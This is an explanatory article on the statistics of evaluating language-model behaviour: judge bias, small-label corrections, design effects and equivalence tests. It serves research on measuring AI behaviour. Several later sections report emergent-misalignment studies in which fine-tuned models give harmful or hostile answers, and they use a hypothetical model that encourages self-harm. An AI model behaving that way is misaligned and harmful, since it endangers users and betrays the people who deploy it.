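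Sharing labels made the error worse in both subjects. PPI++ did best, but its interval for biology still excludes the true difference. Fiedler advises weakening the claim when the judge is this poor, rather than picking the most favourable method.

Fiedler recommends that researchers report J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one is only weak evidence that a shared correction is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still gave a wrong answer with high confidence. A study with 300 judgments per condition can't rule out smaller errors that could affect its results. Detecting a drop in specificity from 95% to 92% with 80% power would take about 1,060 human-labelled responses without the behaviour in each condition.

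### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers often check a judge against people on a small sample, report a high agreement score and then run ordinary statistical tests on the judge's verdicts. Arawjo simulated this practice to test the corrections in evalstats. The main simulation had no true difference between conditions. It varied the size of the judge's bias, its random noise, the number of items, the number of human labels and the type of data. Arawjo modelled the biases on known ones, such as the preference for length. Each of nine corrected tests ran 200 times on each of 2,046 scenarios. Their false positive rates stayed near 5%, while the same tests on uncorrected scores often had far higher rates.

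For ratings on a five-point scale, the uncorrected false positive rate was highest when agreement between the judge and the human was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect", and it returned to normal only above 0.99. A plausible reason is that less random noise in the judge's ratings improves agreement but also makes a slight bias towards one condition easier for a test to detect. The bias itself hardly affects agreement scores, which mostly reflect whether the judge and the human rate the same responses high and low.

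The result was milder for yes-or-no judgments, which most behavioural probes use. For these, a higher Cohen's kappa, the usual score for agreement beyond chance, did go with lower risk. But a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still gave a false positive rate of about 37% in one of the more biased scenarios. In the example above, at a true rate of 10%, the judge's kappa is 0.74 when its specificity is 95% and 0.64 when its specificity is 92%. Both kappas count as "substantial agreement", yet the difference in specificity creates the false gap.

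Arawjo also demonstrates the problem with real data, using 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Six language models scored each essay, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a sample of 30 essays per topic, agreement with trained human raters was 0.66. An ordinary test on the models' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly after Holm's correction. But the human scores for all 860 essays show no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had rated one topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 points too low.

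Prediction-powered inference with the 30 human labels per topic gave a p-value of 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random choices of which essays to label, and the corrected analysis produced a false finding in 3.7% of them, as did the human labels alone. Arawjo chose these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the demonstration shows that such a false finding can happen with a well-checked judge but doesn't measure how often it happens.

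### Corrections with few labels

The evalstats package requires at least 15 human labels per condition before it applies a correction, and Arawjo advises 30 or more. Other work explains this caution by noting that PPI++ has to estimate its weight λ from the same few labels, and the harm from a poor estimate can outweigh the benefit of using the judge.

Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, tested the method on the rate at which language models refuse requests. They repeatedly drew a small labelled sample and 1,000 judged responses from over 50,000 prompts and answers with human labels. Compared with using the human labels alone, PPI++ cut the error by about 30% for some models but increased it by up to 20% for others. They suspect that it fails when the judge's labels vary little, because the formula for λ divides by their variance. If so, it may also fail in probes of rare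 behaviours, where nearly every judgment is a no. A version that shrinks λ towards zero did about 10% better than human labels alone in the cases where PPI++ failed, and evalstats uses a similar adjustment.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated how good a judge must be for PPI++ to help. For normally distributed data, the judge's correlation with the human labels must exceed 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. The threshold is 0.19 with 30 labels and 0.28 with 15, both well below the running example's judge, which has a correlation of 0.75 at a true rate of 10%. The confidence interval is a bigger worry, because the usual formula always makes it narrower than the interval from human labels alone, even when the estimate is less accurate. On protein-structure data with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only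 87% of the time. Estimating λ on one half of the labels and applying it to the other half fixes most of this shortfall, but raises the required correlation.

With yes-or-no data and a true rate of 10%, 15 random human labels include no yes about 21% of the time. The running example's judge will agree with the person on all 15 labels about 43% of the time. With 30 labels, this falls to about 18%. When they agree on every label, prediction-powered inference treats the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented responses to each condition's labels, one with a false yes from the judge and one with a yes the judge missed, much as the Agresti-Coull interval adds yeses and noes.

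### What 300 judgments per condition can afford

The value of a judge depends on its squared correlation with the human labels, ρ². With N judged responses, of which a person labels n, the corrected estimate is about as precise as

n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

human labels would be. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile from a ρ² of about 0.4, and gives the example of 30 labels and 300 judgments, where such a judge adds the equivalent of only 17 labels. The running example's judge has a ρ² of 0.56 at a true rate of 10%. The formula ignores the cost of estimating λ, so the first rows below are optimistic:

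| Human labels per condition | Equivalent labels with the judge | Minimum detectable rise from 10%, human labels alone | Minimum detectable rise from 10%, with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 29 points | 20 points |
| 60 | 108 | 20 points | 14 points |
| 100 | 159 | 15 points | 11 points |
| 300 | 300 | 7.9 points | 7.9 points |

Thirty labels per condition can expose a badly biased judge, but they are too few to correct its errors in a study of a five-point difference. Power to detect a true rise from 10% to 15% would be about 13% after correction. The uncorrected judge gives 30%, but offers no protection against errors that differ by condition. Scoring more responses with this judge helps, but 100 labels combined with its scores never give more precision than about 226 labels alone.

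The simplest option for a study of this size is often to have people label every response. At a minute each, 600 responses take ten hours. Arawjo recommends mixing human and machine judgments only when the full set is too large or too costly to label by hand.

A less laborious option for uncommon behaviours is to have a person check every response the judge marks yes. In the running example, with true rates of 10% and 15%, the person would check about 94 responses across both conditions. If the person's verdicts are right, this removes all the false yeses and the false gap that a difference in specificity causes. Power rises from 30% to about 42%, compared with 46% if people label all 600 responses. The checker shouldn't know which condition a response came from, and should see some of the judge's noes mixed in. The rates will still be too low because the judge's misses remain, and a difference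 in sensitivity can still distort the comparison. But at these rates, a three-point difference in sensitivity shifts the gap by less than half a point.

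## Large effects that need no test, and results that show no effect

The gap in the running example is less than two standard errors wide, so small changes to the design or the test can alter the conclusion. With larger gaps they soon stop mattering. Suppose the new system prompt had produced 75 or 150 yeses instead of 45:

| Yeses in 300 and 300 | Difference | z | p-value | 95% interval for the difference |
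|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 45 | 5 points | 1.85 | 0.064 | −0.3 to +10.3 points |
| 30 and 75 | 15 points | 4.8 | about 1 in a million | +9.0 to +21.0 points |
| 30 and 150 | 40 points | 10.7 | about 1 in 10²⁶ | +33.1 to +46.3 points |

The last two p-values differ by a factor of about 10²⁰, but no sensible researcher would act on one and ignore the other. Neither is accurate, because the normal approximation is poor so far out in the tail. The intervals are still useful, because 75 yeses is consistent with a rise of nine points or of 21, and an operator might tolerate only the smaller rise.

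### A criterion in standard errors

A p-value has nothing left to contribute once no plausible correction could bring the gap back to the threshold. Two corrections matter most for a probe:

1. With 20 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors.
2. A design effect of 3.7, which the earlier example of 30 prompts with ten responses each produced, multiplies the standard error by √3.7, or 1.92.
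3. To survive both, a gap must be at least 3.02 × 1.92 = 5.8 ordinary standard errors.

A workable rule is therefore that a significance test adds little once the gap is six ordinary standard errors wide. From a baseline of 30 yeses, the new prompt would need 89, or nearly 30%. The table applies the design effect to several gaps, assuming different prompts in each condition:

| Yeses in 300 and 300 | Ordinary z | z with a design effect of 3.7 | p-value with the design effect | Comparisons it survives (Bonferroni) |
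|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 45 | 1.85 | 0.96 | 0.34 | none |
| 30 and 75 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.012 | 4 |
| 30 and 89 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 0.002 | 29 |
| 30 and 150 | 10.7 | 5.6 | 0.00000003 | over a million |

If the judgments came from only 30 prompts per condition, even the large rise to 75 yeses would not be statistically significant after correction for 20 comparisons. Its 95% interval would widen from 9–21 points to about 3.5–26.5 points.

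The threshold of six standard errors is a convention, and it is too low when the design effect is large enough. With a design effect of nine, like the one for Gemini in the study of recorded speech, six ordinary standard errors equal only two corrected ones. A researcher therefore has to know how many separate prompts she has before she can call an effect obvious.

### The interocular test

The argument for skipping the test is old. Cook (2009), in *The IOT test*, repeats a story from Sam Savage's book *The Flaw of Averages* about Joe Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic who had his own criterion of significance, the "Inter Ocular Trauma Test". A result passed if its graph hit you between the eyes. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage made the idea well known among psychologists in 1963. They thought good experiments often give results that everyone agrees on without a formal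 test. But they warned that an effect that seems obvious to an enthusiast may be random error to a sceptic, and they considered a little arithmetic an easy way to check.

Some people would always run a formal test because they don't trust judgments made by eye. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), a guide to checking analyses of brain images, recommends formal tests as well as plots, because people read too much into patterns and may miss differences that look small.

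Judging by eye can be made into a formal test. *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014) describes a line-up in which observers look for the plot of the real data among 19 plots of data simulated without the effect. If the real plot looks no different from the others, an observer has a one in 20 chance of picking it. In one line-up, 12 of 72 observers picked the real plot. Guessing would give three or four, so the plot probably did look different, but five in six observers missed the difference.

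A more basic problem with a chart of rates is that the bars don't show the number of judgments. Bars at 10% and 25% look the same whether they stand for 30 and 75 yeses out of 300 judgments each or 2 and 5 yeses out of 20 each. The difference in the second case has a p-value of about 0.21.

For yes-or-no counts, the sceptics' case for arithmetic is persuasive, because checking the six-standard-error rule is in effect a very strict test. Omitting the p-value after that saves one number in the report and very little work. The report does lose useful information without the interval, because a reader who already believes that there is a rise still needs to know how large it could be.

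### What a large gap leaves open

A gap of ten standard errors rules out chance in the sampling that the standard error describes, but it doesn't show what caused the gap or whether it would appear with other prompts or another judge. Research on emergent misalignment has run into all of these problems. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code could make it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, while matched control models did not change in this way.

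Even a large effect can be uncertain when the judgments come from few prompts. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect by training a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on risky financial advice. They used eight harmless questions, credited partly to Betley and colleagues, and sampled 50 answers to each, for 400 judgments. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 400 judgments carry as much information about questions of this kind as about 25 independent ones. A rate of 20% would then be only about two and a half standard errors above zero, compared with ten if all 400 judgments were treated as independent.

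Small question sets are common in this field. According to *Position*, a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions and some use fewer than ten.

A larger set gives more precise results. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) put 168 prompts to three models, one trained on medical data, one on financial data and one on sports data, and sampled eight responses to each prompt from each model. The misalignment rates were 26.8% (360 of 1,344), 34.5% (464) and 27.3% (367), in that order. With the same assumed correlation, the design effect is 3.1, and even the lowest rate is more than 12 standard errors above zero after correcting for it. The difference between the medical and financial models is 4.3 standard errors before the correction but only about 2.5 after it,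 so it still needs a test, preferably a paired one because the models shared their prompts.

Gupta and colleagues rescored the same responses with different judge models and slightly different rules, such as whether a score exactly on the threshold counts as misaligned. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. In a probe with 300 judgments per condition, those rates would mean about 11 and 39 responses judged misaligned, a difference of four standard errors even though the responses are identical. A new result is therefore comparable with a published rate only if both studies scored responses in the same way.

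Rao and colleagues first found that training on safe financial advice removed the misalignment within 40 examples, and that the model then stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again. The change was large and quick, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so safety was confounded with length. When they matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the recovered model again. A test on the original data would have confirmed a real difference between the training sets, but it would not have shown whether safety or length was responsible.

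The choice of baseline can mislead in a similar way. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model on two harmless but odd data sets, one of unpopular aesthetic preferences and one with scatological themes, and 5.88% and 4.52% of its coherent responses, respectively, counted as misaligned. Researchers who compare a model trained on harmful data with the original model may therefore attribute to the harmful content an effect that any unusual training data can cause. A fairer baseline is a model trained for a similar length on harmless data that is similarly odd.

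Collecting more responses from one training run doesn't show how much the result would vary if the researcher trained the model again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models with 13 training sets and found that the models varied greatly in how easily they became misaligned, with no clear relation to their size. Part of that variation could be chance in the training, because the study didn't repeat all 104 combinations with new random seeds, which would have taken much more computing time.

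Choosing prompts after seeing the results can create a very large gap between two conditions that don't differ. Suppose a researcher tries 600 prompts under a baseline and a new system prompt, and every prompt has a 10% chance of a yes under each. She can expect 54 prompts with a yes only under the new system prompt, 54 with a yes only in the baseline, six with a yes in both and 486 with none. If she drops the 54 with a yes only in the baseline as unsuitable, along with 246 that gave no yeses, she has 300 prompts left. The rates on these are 2% in the baseline and 20% under the new system prompt, seven standard errors apart. New responses to the same 300 prompts would bring both rates back to about 10%.

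Milder selection than this exaggerates effects too. The study of 168 prompts also measured how much training had shifted each model's preference towards a fixed misaligned answer. The average shifts were between 0.41 and 0.47 on 50 pairs of answers curated from the medical model's outputs. On ten validation pairs, they were about a third smaller, at about 0.29 for all three models. Nine of the ten pairs were still positive for each model. Selection may explain the drop, although ten pairs are too few to be sure.

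In 2011 Daryl Bem published nine psychology experiments, with over 1,000 participants, that seemed to show future events affecting people's earlier responses. Their combined result was 6.66 standard errors from zero, which passes the six-standard-error rule. Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011), in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, argued that Bem's analysis was partly exploratory, and called the evidence "weak to nonexistent" after a Bayesian reanalysis. Bem objected that four of the nine experiments were replications of others in the set. A researcher who suspects selection in her own probe can resolve the question more easily than psychologists could, by choosing the analysis in advance and running it once on new prompts.

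### Why a non-significant result does not show equality

A researcher may want to show that a change makes no difference, for example that a cheaper model flatters users no more often than the old one. A p-value above 0.05 can't show this, because a study with 300 judgments per condition often misses a real difference of a few percentage points.

If "not significant" counted as "equal", the easiest way to show that a new model is safe would be to collect very few judgments.

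A study can show that two models' true rates differ by less than some amount that matters. The researcher chooses this amount, called the equivalence margin, before seeing the data. No finite study could prove that the rates are identical, and they almost never are.

### Two one-sided tests

Write Δ for the margin, d for the observed difference and SE for its standard error. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that the true difference is zero. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that it is at least Δ in one direction or the other, and makes the researcher produce evidence against that. The usual method runs two one-sided tests (TOST):

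1. To reject a true fall of Δ or more, she needs (d + Δ)/SE to be greater than 1.645.
2. To reject a true rise of Δ or more, she needs (Δ − d)/SE to be greater than 1.645.
3. If both tests reject, she declares the conditions equivalent within the margin.

A standard normal variable has a 5% chance of exceeding 1.645. The two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons because a true difference can't be both a large rise and a large fall. To declare equivalence wrongly, a researcher would have to pass the one test that should have failed, which happens at most 5% of the time.

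Both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 SE, lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has a 5% error rate.

Suppose both conditions give exactly 30 yeses in 300. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.09/300), or 2.4 points, so the 90% interval runs from −4.0 to +4.0 points. Identical counts are the strongest possible evidence for equivalence at this rate, but they don't establish it within a margin of three points, because each one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.11. In the running example, the 90% interval is +0.6 to +9.4 points, so the non-significant result can't rule out a rise of nine points.

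For the number of judgments, assume that the true rates are equal. The observed difference can then stray too far in either direction, so the 20% risk of failure splits into 10% on each side, and the corresponding normal value is 1.28 instead of 0.84:

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p)/Δ²

For a true rate of 10% in both conditions, this gives:

| Margin | Judgments per condition for 80% power | Power with 300 per condition |
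|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 3,850 | almost none |
| 3 points | about 1,710 | almost none |
| 5 points | about 620 | 31% |
| 7 points | about 315 | 77% |
| 10 points | about 155 | 98% |

These figures assume that the true rates are equal. If they are 10% and 11%, showing that the difference is less than three points takes about 2,900 judgments per condition, because the true difference is already a third of that margin.

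In the study of 168 prompts, the misalignment rates of the medical and sports models differ by only half a percentage point, but the data don't establish that the rates are within three points of each other. If the 1,344 judgments for each model were independent, the 90% interval for the difference would be −2.3 to +3.3 points, which extends slightly beyond that margin. With a design effect of 3.1 and no adjustment for the prompts the models share, the interval would be −4.4 to +5.5 points.

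Equal overall rates can also hide changes that cancel out. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could behave very differently, and that a low overall rate could hide substantial shifts in individual behaviours. If a probe combines several behaviours into one rate, a claim of equivalence applies only to that combined rate.

### Ten failed equivalence tests for Gemma 4

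Equivalence tests are rare in evaluations of language models. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, used them on Google's Gemma 4-e4b. The model read two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and had to choose one. Fitch measured how much the documents' order affected the choice, using 13 pairs of words and ten versions of the surrounding text.

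Fitch treated any effect of position smaller than 0.15 nats as trivial. The margin is in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of odds, because the outcome was a log-probability rather than a yes-or-no count. At even odds, a shift of 0.15 nats moves the probability of a word from 50% to about 54%.

The equivalence test failed in all ten versions, but for two different reasons that the test result alone does not distinguish. In eight versions, the whole 90% interval lay beyond the margin, which is evidence that the model favoured the first document by more than a trivial amount. In the other two, the intervals were −0.262 to −0.082 and −0.293 to −0.091. Both exclude zero, so the model did favour the first document, but both include the margin of −0.15, so the bias may or may not be trivial.

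With a margin of 0.30 nats instead of 0.15, both of the undecided versions would have passed, so a researcher has to fix the margin beforehand. The bootstrap intervals are also approximate because there are only 13 pairs of words, and one of the eight clear results passed by less than 0.01.

The study also contains the error that equivalence tests are meant to prevent. Fitch tested whether a repeated phrase next to the answer caused the preference for the first document. If it did, removing the phrase should weaken the preference and give a positive difference. In one comparison the difference was +0.110, with a 95% interval from −0.081 to +0.287. Fitch says this comparison "found nothing" and treats it as enough on its own to refute the explanation. But the estimate is positive, as the explanation predicts, and the interval includes effects nearly twice the study's own margin. Another comparison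 is better evidence against the explanation, because removing the phrase there clearly strengthened the preference.

### Detectable differences and differences that matter

The number of judgments determines which differences a study can detect, but whether a difference matters depends on what the behaviour does to people. With 300 judgments per condition, a new system prompt that raises the share of replies opening with a greeting from 10% to 50% gives a z of 10.7, but probably nobody needs to act on it. With 100,000 judgments per condition, even a rise from 10.0% to 10.4% has a p-value of about 0.003.

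A result can be both statistically significant and equivalent. With 10,000 judgments per condition and observed rates of 10% and 11%, the p-value is 0.02 and the 90% confidence interval for the difference is +0.3 to +1.7 points. The rates differ, but the whole interval is well inside a three-point equivalence margin.

For rare harmful behaviour, however, a study can miss a small difference that matters. Suppose a model encourages self-harm in 0.1% of relevant conversations, and an update raises this to 0.3%. That is a rise of only 0.2 percentage points, but it means 2,000 more harmful replies per million such conversations. With 300 judgments per condition, about 30% of studies would record no yeses in either condition, and only about 1% would find a significant difference. Detecting the rise with 80% power would take about 7,800 judgments per condition.

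An equivalence test with a badly chosen margin would make this worse. If neither version produced any yeses, the 90% Newcombe interval for the difference would be −0.9 to +0.9 points, which is inside a three-point margin. The researcher could correctly report that the two versions are equivalent within three points, even though the harmful replies had tripled. At a baseline of 0.1%, a three-point margin would allow a thirtyfold increase. For rare behaviours, the margin has to be based on how many harmful replies the operator would accept, and 300 judgments will usually be far too few to show equivalence within that margin.

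Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to state the base rate of rare misbehaviour and to discuss significance when there are only a few positives among many negatives. A severe behaviour may not need a comparison. If a person reads one response and confirms that the model gave dangerous advice, that response shows the model can do so, whatever the p-value for the difference between conditions.
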